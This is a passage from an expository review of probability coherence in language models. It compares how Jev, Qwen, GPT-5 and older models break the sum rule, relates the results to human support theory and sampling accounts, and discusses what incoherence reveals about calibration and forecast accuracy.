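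Each item has three pairs of a label and its negation, for a total of 480:

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of a pair, minus one | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

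If a first-token probability above 0.5 counts as "yes" and one below it as "no", Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. The largest errors concern entailment. On average, Qwen gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". These sum to 0.53 instead of 1.

For the same questions, Qwen's average sum for a pair is less than one when it is computed from first-token probabilities and more than one when it is computed from stated probabilities.

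The stated probabilities were also coarse, with 70 percent of the 960 numbers either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair with one of each sums to exactly one, which helps explain why deviations above 0.1 were rarer than for Jev. But if the model answers 0.95 to both questions, the sum is 1.9, which is how the average error can still be almost twice Jev's.

The three single labels form a partition, so their probabilities should sum to one as well. Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to 0.71 on average, and to less than one on 132 items. Jev's excess resembles a pattern that support theory describes in human judgment, but Qwen's shortfall is the opposite.

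### How small errors add up to 0.14

Since exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent probabilities for the labels of an item must average 1/3, whatever the item says. Coherent probabilities for their complements must average 2/3. Li and colleagues used this to find which question forms cause the errors. Adding the differences they report to these targets gives the following average probabilities of "yes":

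| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's probability for a single label is 0.047 too high on average. Adding up three labels counts this excess three times, which gives 0.141 and explains the total of 1.14. A complement pair contains one such label and its negation. Jev's probability for the negated label is only 0.007 too high on average, so the pair's total is too high by 0.054. Testing only complement pairs would therefore reveal less than half of the error in the partition.

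Errors can also cancel. Jev's probability for "Y or Z" is 0.043 too low, which almost exactly offsets its excess for X, so the two answers sum to 1.004 on average even though both are biased. The errors don't cancel in every pair, so the sums for individual pairs are still off by 0.054 on average.

By the same calculation, Qwen's stated probabilities for the three labels sum to an average of about 0.91 on the premise-and-hypothesis items and about 1.22 on the medical ones. These errors partly offset each other, so the overall sum of about 1.03 looks nearly coherent.

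Qwen's first-token probabilities are too low for all three question forms, especially for complements. The word "not" can't be the main reason, because "Y or Z" describes the same complement without it and has an even larger shortfall. Part of that shortfall may come from how the probabilities were measured. For 30 percent of the "Y or Z" questions, less than 80 percent of the first-token probability was on "yes" or "no", perhaps because the model was about to name a label instead. Leaving out these cases reduced the average error for pairs of X and "Y or Z" from 0.343 to 0.278, so most of the error remained.

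### Checks on the comparison

A system whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 has little room to violate the complement rule. To check whether Jev seemed more coherent only because it was more confident, Li and colleagues compared the two systems on 253 pairs in which both gave similar probabilities to the single label. Jev's average error on these pairs was 0.028, and the error of Qwen's first-token readout was 0.257, a difference as large as in the full set.

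"Not contradiction" and "not negative" are double negatives, which a model could misread. Without these labels, Jev's error fell slightly to 0.057, while Qwen's rose to 0.385 because Qwen had been more coherent on them than on the other labels.

Random variation between repeated answers explains little of the error. The researchers sent every question to Jev twice and estimated that a coherent system with the same variation would show an average error of 0.013, about a fifth of the 0.064 they found. Averaging Jev's two answers reduced the error only to 0.063. The corresponding noise estimate for Qwen's first-token readout was 0.006.

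The systems also differ in when their errors are larger. Jev's average error was 0.142 when its probability for a single label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token errors were about 0.3 at every level of confidence. On the premise-and-hypothesis items, Qwen's errors were larger when the human labelers disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.45), while Jev's showed no clear relation to disagreement (0.08).

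The researchers used only one wording for each form of the question. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negations. Some of the apparent failure of logic may therefore be sensitivity to wording, which ordinary paraphrases could also trigger. The researchers also compared only one version of Jev with one language model without written reasoning, so we can't conclude from their results how language models in general compare with models like Jev.

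### When the readout hardly matters

Changing how probabilities were read from Qwen more than halved its average error. But *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) compared four methods on older models and found only small differences between them for the two largest models.

The researchers had GPT-4o write uncertain claims, such as one about whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They removed near-duplicates and claims that couldn't reasonably have a probability, which left 517. GPT-4o also wrote the complement of each claim, and the researchers checked the complements by hand. They used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 for the test, though they tested GPT-4o on only 100.

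The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage five times and average the answers. Another adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In the argumentative method, the model writes arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against each of those, and rates their strength. A formula then combines the ratings. The fourth method takes the five most likely tokens for the percentage and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. In the researchers' example, "95" has a probability of 0.803 and "90" has 0.179, and the weighted average of these and three less likely numbers is 94.

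The table shows how often the probabilities of a claim and its complement summed to more than 1.1 or less than 0.9:

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Argumentative | Token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% | 57% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 82% | 74% | not used |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 93% | 72% | not used |

The token average measures something different from Qwen's first-token readout. Li and colleagues used the probability that the model says "yes". Freedman and Toni averaged the percentages that the model might write, weighted by the probability of each. Because this is an average of stated probabilities, it makes sense that it gave nearly the same results as asking five times.

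The failure rates may be high partly because of the claims and the prompt. The researchers asked for confidence that a statement is "correct, accurate, and truthful", and a model could give low confidence to both a vague claim and its negation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers ran the ones with public weights in compressed form to save computing power. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current models.

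### Questions that force a sum of one

When a question lists all the labels and asks which one applies, the probabilities of the answers sum to one by construction. For Qwen, Li and colleagues gave each of the three labels a letter and divided each letter's first-token probability by the total for all three. If A has 0.30, B 0.24 and C 0.06, the total is 0.60 and the resulting probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Jev's probabilities for such questions also always sum to one.

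The division hides the other 0.40. The final probabilities are the same whether it went to other ways of writing the same letters or to the beginning of "None of these". In this experiment, the letters typically received more than 99 percent of the probability, so little was missing. The choice question also hides Jev's tendency to give every label too much probability, because the total is fixed at one.

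Dividing the separate yes/no answers by their sum doesn't make them match the choice answers. The division reduced the average difference between the yes/no and choice probabilities for the same label from 0.131 to 0.085 for Qwen's first-token readout, but slightly increased it for Jev, from 0.091 to 0.096. The answers to the two forms of the question must therefore differ in more than their totals.

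Li and colleagues report that the company TypeSafe explains such differences by saying that a yes/no question is absolute, while a choice question is relative to its options. For example, an employer might give each of two applicants a 0.2 probability of being suitable. If the employer is then asked which applicant is more suitable, the two probabilities must still sum to one. The answers to the two kinds of question are consistent because they concern different events.

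Li and colleagues reply that their questions ruled this out. Each one stated that exactly one of the three labels applies, so "Is the label neutral?" and the option "neutral" in the choice question describe the same event. The objection therefore fails as a defense of Jev's probabilities, which are incoherent for the questions asked. But TypeSafe's distinction could still help explain the error. If Jev scores how well each label fits by itself and gives little weight to the statement that only one applies, two labels that both fit fairly well could each get a high probability. The experiment didn't test this, and Jev's design isn't public.

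Putting all ten questions into a single request made no difference to Jev. The average error on complement pairs was 0.064 either way, and the answers changed no more than when the researchers repeated a request. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, became almost perfectly coherent in the stock experiment when it was given all its questions together.

Even when the total is correct, the split between the options may be wrong. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested this with random events whose probabilities follow from the prompt. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the color he grabs. The probability of red should be about 50 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent.

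Lovering and colleagues, who presented their work at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, wrote 165,000 problems of this kind with different colors and numbers. Before chat training, the eight models with public weights put only 30 to 54 percent of the next-token probability on the two colors. After chat training, and with a prompt asking them to match their probabilities to the numbers, the same models put 54 to 100 percent there, and the four OpenAI models put essentially all of it there. Every model still split the probability less accurately than a simple rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous color. The usual error was to put too much on one option. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

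The order of the options also mattered. When the prompt to GPT-4o mini mentioned purple marbles before white ones, the model favored purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, even when there were more white marbles. When the prompt mentioned white first, the model tended to favor the more numerous color. So if the bag contains more white marbles, the model will give purple a probability above one half in the first order, and will probably give white a probability above one half in the second. Each prompt's probabilities sum to about one, but purple's probability from the first prompt and white's from the second would then sum to more than one.

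Forecasting competitions have a practical reason to ask for the probabilities of all the options together. In Metaculus's tournaments for automated forecasters, bots answer a multiple-choice question by submitting a list of probabilities. Metaculus compares forecasts using logarithmic scores, and the usual logarithmic score for such questions depends only on the probability given to the option that happened. If the list didn't have to sum to one, a bot could submit 0.99 for every option and always score well. But the submitted list doesn't show whether the underlying model was coherent, because the bot's developer may have asked it about each option separately and divided the answers by their total.

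## Explanations drawn from human probability judgment

People also break the sum rule systematically. Their probabilities for an event and its complement sum to about one on average, but when they judge three or more exclusive outcomes separately, the total usually exceeds one. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and some researchers have applied them to language models.

### How people's judgments add up

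Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, assigned at random:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
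| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from 134 to 194 percent. Each physician judged only one outcome, so the design resembles testing a language model on each outcome in a separate conversation.

If the explanation is simply that people overestimate whatever a question asks about, the probabilities of an event and its complement should also sum to more than one. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by describing the same patient to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which sum to 99 percent (confidence interval 94 to 104).

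Averages like these can hide large individual errors, and people don't always obey the rule for complements even on average. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* calculates an average sum of 0.916 from the results of an earlier study by Villejoubert and Mandel. Asking for a number may also help people reach a sum of one. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, argues that people who give a number are in effect dividing a 100-point scale between two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the alternative.

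The way possibilities are described influences people's judgments even when the total is fixed. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that doesn't start, into branches. One group of mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 imagined cars belonged to each. Another group saw the tree without three of its branches. All the cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems", but *Fault Trees* found that people were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. They also considered a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches.

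Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They told the doctors that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Some doctors saw a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31 percent on the shorter list and 16 percent on the longer one.

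### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by assigning probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description A has a support value s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the probability of A, as opposed to an alternative B, as

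P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Swapping A and B gives s(B) over the same total, so the two probabilities always sum to one.

With three candidates, the alternative to "Adams wins" is "Adams does not win", which combines Baker and Clark in one vague description. Support theory assumes that this description gets no more support than Baker and Clark would get separately. Koehler and colleagues express the loss as a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose the candidates have support of 5, 3 and 2, and w is 0.7. The three probabilities are then:

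- Adams: 5/(5 + 0.7 × 5) = 0.588
- Baker: 3/(3 + 0.7 × 7) = 0.380
- Clark: 2/(2 + 0.7 × 8) = 0.263

They sum to 1.23. With a weight of 1, they would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The theory also predicts that an event seems more probable when its description lists the possibilities it contains, which is called the unpacking effect. In the example, "Adams does not win" has a probability of 3.5/8.5, or 0.412. "Baker or Clark wins" describes the same event, but naming the two candidates can raise their combined support from 3.5 to as much as 5, and the probability to as much as 0.5. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that this happens because a detailed description can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and draw their attention to ones they already knew about.

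Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 Stanford students and staff, who estimated how likely various college students were to be majoring in different subjects. Each of those college students majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the participants knew only one course the student had taken. The researchers explained in the instructions that giving one major 35 percent meant giving the others 65 percent in total. Even so, only 7 of the 115 gave the four majors probabilities that summed to one or less.

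The totals were higher for courses typical of the social sciences, such as statistics, than for atypical courses, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They explain it by letting the weight fall as support for the major being judged rises, with w = 1 − b × s(A). Suppose b is 0.05 and all four majors have equal support. If each has support of 2, the weight is 0.9 and the probabilities sum to 1.08. If each has support of 8, the weight is 0.6 and they sum to 1.43.

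### Random misreading

In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people's underlying probabilities are coherent, but that random errors distort the answers. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones, and misreads each day with probability d. If it rained on a share p of the days, the person correctly counts a share p(1 − d) as rainy and wrongly counts a further (1 − p)d. The average estimate is therefore

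p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Misreading moves every probability towards 0.5, as hedging would in a language model. A misreading rate of 0.1 moves each probability a fifth of the way there.

For n exclusive outcomes whose true probabilities sum to one, we add up n such estimates. The terms with p add up to 1 − 2d, and the remaining terms to nd, so the total is 1 + (n − 2)d:

| Number of outcomes | Total | Total if d = 0.1 |
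|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 + d | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 + 3d | 1.3 |

The formula explains why complements sum to one on average while larger partitions sum to more, but it has trouble with the physicians' answers. Their total of 1.64 for four outcomes requires d = 0.32. The formula never gives an average answer below d, and the physicians gave death in hospital only 14 percent, so d can be at most 0.14. That limits the total to 1.28, just below the confidence interval. This isn't decisive, because there were only about 13 physicians per outcome and the misreading rate may vary between questions.

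Support theory can reproduce all four averages with a weight of about 0.41 and underlying shares of 6, 13, 33 and 48 percent. This is weak evidence for it, because the theory has as many adjustable numbers as there are averages to match. The enhancement effect is a better test. If the misreading rate is constant, the total for four outcomes doesn't depend on the evidence, but Koehler and colleagues found that the total did depend on it.

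### A few imagined cases and a prior

In 2020, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a different account, the Bayesian sampler. In their account, a person imagines a few cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior, which is an expectation held in advance. Using a prior is sensible with so few cases, because someone who relied on a single imagined case alone would have to answer 0 or 1.

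Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the formulas for a prior that favors neither answer. It has the same effect as adding β cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. If the event happens in x of N imagined cases, the estimate is (x + β)/(N + 2β). On average x is Np, so the average estimate is

[N/(N + 2β)] × p + β/(N + 2β).

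If we call the last term d, the factor in front of p is 1 − 2d, which makes this the same formula as for random misreading. The total for n outcomes is therefore

1 + (n − 2) × β/(N + 2β).

With eight imagined cases and β = 1, the last fraction is 0.1, and the answers for three outcomes sum to 1.1. With no imagined cases, every answer is 0.5, so the answers for n outcomes sum to n/2.

### Eight identities and four older models

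Zhu and Griffiths tested these predictions on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters. All four date from 2023 or earlier. The questions used 24 pairs of events, 12 about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and 12 about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the European Union by 2025. For each pair, the models had to give the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B but not A", replying with only a number.

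The researchers combined the answers into eight identities, which are sums and differences that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). It has two positive and two negative terms, so a pull towards 0.5 adds d twice and subtracts it twice, leaving zero. Another, P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), has one more positive term than negative, so it should equal d. Across the eight identities, both accounts of human judgment predict zero for two, d for four and 2d for two.

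All four models showed this pattern, as people do. The larger model in each family deviated less from zero than the smaller one, but no model was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times and found that answers near 0.5 varied more than answers near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

The pattern has other possible causes. Zhu and Griffiths note that always answering 0.5 would also produce it, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1. So would overestimating every probability. If each answer is too high by c, an identity with one extra positive term comes out at c, and an identity with two comes out at 2c. Asking about both an event and its complement would distinguish overestimation from a pull towards the middle, but the researchers didn't ask about "not A" alone. The greater variation near 0.5 is also only weak evidence, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little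 room to vary.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models resemble the Bayesian sampler because predicting the next word can amount to Bayesian inference about the event's probability. Their derivation assumes that word order does not matter, which they concede may not be true of tokens. The sampler also predicts that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one only if the prior favors neither answer, and the derivation does not show that it should.

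### GPT-5 and 553 people

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, gave a very different result. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared it with 553 Americans who had taken part in an earlier study shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had answered 78 questions about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win in three states. Some questions covered one state, and others combined two states with "and", "or" or "given".

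GPT-5 answered the questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state. Like the participants, it was instructed to give first impressions and to answer as if the result were unknown.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one, Trump and Biden in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from one, all four results in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
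| "A and B" judged more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The individual participants' sums for Trump and Biden were off by a quarter on average, so the medical students' figure of 99 percent doesn't show how coherent a single person is. A pull towards 0.5 can't by itself explain the figure for four results, because someone who answered 0.5 every time would reach a total of 2, only 1 above the correct total.

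The procedure may explain much of why GPT-5's sums were almost perfect. With each question, the researchers gave the model its seven most recent questions and answers, to imitate a person's limited memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 judged Trump's chances in Ohio after Biden's, it could always see its answer about Biden and subtract it from 100. This explanation is less complete for the four joint results, because the relevant answers could be more than seven questions apart.

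Imannezhad and colleagues argue that coherence depends on how a forecaster generates probabilities and that the memory window should have only a minor influence. But they didn't vary the window's length, and they say their conclusions depend on the length they chose. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke far fewer rules when it answered related questions in one conversation than in separate ones, so the window could matter a great deal. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would be coherent across separate conversations.

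GPT-5's probability for Trump was on average 82 points higher than for Biden in Missouri and 39 points lower in Michigan, so it was not simply answering 50 to everything. Its sums were at least as coherent in a version about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, which it answered in 100 of the roles, so knowledge of the real result doesn't explain them either.

GPT-5 still made mistakes on "and" and "or" questions. Nearly all of them involved only one of the two parts. For example, it judged "A and B" more probable than A but not more probable than B, while people often ranked "A and B" above both. GPT-5's two types of error were also strongly correlated across the 553 runs (0.97, compared with 0.03 for people). Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign of a single cause that differs from the human one, but warn that the correlation could result from GPT-5 making so few errors.

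### Human accounts and the three-label answers

The three-label study by Li and colleagues provides a sharper test of the human accounts, because the systems answered each question separately and the questions include each label's negation. The table compares the average results with what the accounts predict:

| | Support theory | Misreading or sampler | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
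| "X" plus "not X" | 1 | 1 | 1.054 | 0.736 |
| Sum of the three labels | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1.141 | 0.714 |
| "Y or Z" minus "not X" | 0 or more | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 |

Jev's total for the three labels fits all three accounts, but Qwen's first-token total, which is less than one, fits none of them. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions under which people's probabilities for a partition also sum to less than one, and they attribute this partly to differences in how people gather supporting evidence. Qwen's shortfall, however, also appears in complement pairs.

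Neither system showed the unpacking effect. Both gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", although support theory predicts an equal or higher one. One reason may be that every question began by defining all three labels, so naming Y and Z added no possibilities that the question hadn't already listed. Naming them could still have made them more prominent, which was enough to affect the physicians' judgments, but the systems' probabilities shifted in the opposite direction.

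The misreading formula matches Jev's average probability for "Y or Z" surprisingly well, but matches its average for "not X" less well. For three labels, the formula gives a total of 1 + d, where d is the misreading rate. Jev's total was 1.141, so its misreading rate would be 0.141. At that rate, the formula predicts an average of 0.620 for both "Y or Z" and "not X". Jev's averages were 0.624 for "Y or Z" and 0.674 for "not X".

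The match does not hold for individual answers. With a rate of 0.141, the average answer to any question should be between 0.141 and 0.859, but some of Jev's answers were as extreme as 0.01 or 0.99. In the Bayesian sampler, a pull of this size with β = 1 implies about five imagined cases, so repeated answers to an evenly balanced question would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. Jev's repeated answers differed by only 0.012 on average. The formula may therefore describe some of Jev's averages, but Jev is unlikely to produce them by drawing a few samples.

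### Leaning towards the middle or towards an answer

The human formulas describe a lean towards 0.5, which cancels in a complement pair. A lean towards "yes" or "no" doesn't cancel, because it moves both answers in the same direction. We can include both by adding a term c to the earlier formula:

(1 − 2d)p + d + c.

A positive c means a lean towards "yes", and a negative c a lean towards "no". A complement pair now sums to 1 + 2c, and n exclusive outcomes sum to 1 + (n − 2)d + nc. The average sum of the pairs therefore gives c, and the total for the partition then gives d. Applied to the averages that Li and colleagues report, this yields:

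| | Lean towards "yes" (c) | Lean towards 0.5 (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.027 | 0.060 |
| Qwen, first token | −0.132 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, stated | +0.028 | −0.056 |

On this reading, more than half of Jev's excess of 0.141 comes from its lean towards "yes" (3 × 0.027 = 0.081). The resemblance to human judgment accounts for only the remaining 0.060. Qwen's first-token answers lean towards 0.5 more than Jev's do, but a strong lean towards "no" outweighs this. The lean towards "no" also explains why Qwen so often answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. Qwen's stated probabilities have a negative d, so they lean away from 0.5, which is consistent with a model that mostly answers 0.05 or 0.95.

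Two adjustable numbers can always match two averages, so the test is the question about "Y or Z". With these values, the average for "Y or Z" should equal that for "not X", but the measured "Y or Z" average is lower by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. Some versions of the misreading account assume more noise for complicated statements, which would lower the expected "Y or Z" average by moving it closer to 0.5.

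The leans also vary between questions. Jev's lean towards "yes" nearly disappeared where it was confident about the label, and Qwen's lean towards "no" was strongest for "entailment". A single lean towards "yes" or "no" therefore describes the direction of a model's average error but can't be used to predict its answer to a particular question.

Qwen's answers also lean toward "no" when probabilities are read from its first token, but toward "yes" when it writes them as numbers. Support theory, random misreading and the Bayesian sampler all attribute the error to how a person weighs or recalls evidence, and none of them explains this reversal.

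A lean towards 0.5 could matter more for GPT-5.1, whose probabilities for larger partitions still didn't sum to one when Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs. With the variation between runs removed, the typical error in those totals is about 0.41. For five outcomes, a lean of d = 0.14 would produce an error of this size, but only by making the totals too high, and the published squared deviations don't show whether they were above or below one.

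## What a violation says about the reliability of an answer

If a model's probabilities for Adams, Baker and Clark sum to 1.2, at least one of them is wrong, and simple arithmetic gives the smallest error that is possible. Let the model's probabilities for n outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, be p₁ to pₙ, with a sum of 1 + e. The true probabilities q₁ to qₙ sum to 1, so the differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to e. Positive and negative differences partly cancel in that total. Without their signs, the differences therefore add up to at least |e|:

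Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≥ |e|.

If the probabilities of n outcomes sum to 1 + e, their errors total at least |e|. The average error is then at least |e|/n, so at least one probability is off by that much or more. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) sums to 1.2, so its total error is at least 0.2, and at least one probability is off by at least 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

If a model gives probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), we can tell from their sum of 1.2 that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), only the answer about Adams is wrong. If they are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), only the answer about Clark is wrong. The errors may also be much larger than the excess of 0.2. If the true probabilities are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the errors are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, which still add up to 0.2.

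When events don't form a partition, the arbitrage profit replaces |e|/n as the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one answer must differ from its true probability by at least this amount. For Mistral Small 3.2 in the stock experiment, this minimum error was about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day.

When the probabilities sum to one, the lower bound on the error is zero, but the actual error can still be large. For example, a forecaster who gives the losing candidate a probability of one and every other candidate zero has probabilities that sum correctly.

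### When incoherence proves miscalibration

Before the result is known, a single answer between 0 and 1 can't be shown to be wrong unless the event is certain or impossible, but two answers together can be. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that answers 0.8 to a question and 0.8 to its negation. Together, these answers have an average error of at least 0.3.

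Kato's preprint examines what answers that violate the sum rule prove about calibration, which concerns many cases. If the answers to each question are calibrated, their average equals the frequency of the event, and the frequencies of the outcomes in a partition always sum to one. Calibrated probabilities for a partition must therefore sum to one on average, though not in every case. If their average sum is not one, the answers to at least one of the questions are miscalibrated.

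TypeSafe's documentation describes its Jev model as calibrated, but one version gave a question and its negation probabilities that summed to 1.19. Kato notes that the model could still be calibrated, because errors in other cases may cancel this one. Calibration is harder to reconcile with sums that exceed one on average, as they do in Jev's answers about single labels. Li and colleagues point out that this average excess is a calibration error as well as an incoherence, and that they could measure it without knowing which labels were right.

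The size of the incoherence can overstate the miscalibration. Kato's example has four equally common cases, shown here with one possible pattern of results:

| Answer for A | Answer for not-A | Sum | Does A happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | Yes |

With these results, every answer for A is exactly right. The answer 0.5 for not-A is calibrated, because not-A happens in one of the two cases. Only the answers 0.75 and 0.25 are miscalibrated, each by 0.25. They make up half the answers for not-A, so the average error for not-A is 0.125. The average error for A is zero, so the average over both questions is 1/16.

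Kato proves that 1/16 is the smallest calibration error that any pattern of results could give, so the answers establish only that the error is at least that large. The pairs are on average 3/16 from coherence, but reporting that figure as the degree of miscalibration would claim three times as much error as the answers establish.

Kato applied a related lower bound to four predictors, including a commercial model that returns probabilities, on two public classification datasets. One of the eight combinations didn't meet the preregistered criterion for a full test. The other seven were all miscalibrated, with lower bounds on average calibration error ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

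These bounds apply to the questions as a group. For any one question whose event is uncertain, some pattern of results would make its answers calibrated and leave all the error in the answers to the other questions. To attribute the error to a particular question, one needs outside evidence that the answers to the others are reliable.

### Coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate

A violation could still be a useful warning if incoherence and error usually occurred together. In a peer-reviewed 2025 conference paper, Paleka and colleagues compared the two across forecasters built on eight models. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason in writing.

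The researchers calculated each forecaster's Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and on questions written from news articles, all of which had resolved by late August 2024. They left out forecasters that scored worse than someone who always answers 0.5. Then they correlated the Brier scores with the sizes of the violations, using their logarithmic market score and their score based on sampling error. A positive number in the table means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate:

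| Check | Websites, market score | Websites, sampling score | News, market score | News, sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

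The complement check, the simplest test of the sum rule, predicted accuracy fairly well on the website questions. On the news questions, forecasters with larger complement violations were, if anything, more accurate. Checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy most consistently. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 from a small group of forecasters, so some of its size may be due to luck.

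Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the relation to better models doing better at both tasks. For comparison, they measured how error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated somewhat more strongly.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relation among their 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score. Part of this correlation could come from models having memorized the stock returns during training, which would make their answers both accurate and coherent.

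Neither study shows that a model's incoherent answers are less accurate than its coherent ones. Suppose one model's complement pairs miss a sum of one by 0.05 on average and its Brier score is 0.15, while a second model's pairs miss by 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.20. The first model is both more coherent and more accurate, but the second model's pairs that sum to 1.3 may be just as accurate as its pairs that sum to one. Better training could improve a model's overall coherence and accuracy even if the coherence of a particular answer doesn't predict its accuracy.

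### Two routes to one probability

Testing whether the link exists within a model requires comparing the model's answers with known probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a small single-author preprint, does this for seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

It tests the law of total probability, which follows from the sum rule. Let z stand for the possible states of something hidden, exactly one of which is the true state. The events "X happens and the state is z" exclude one another and together make up X, so their probabilities add up to P(X). Each of them equals the probability of the state times the probability of X given that state:

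P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z).

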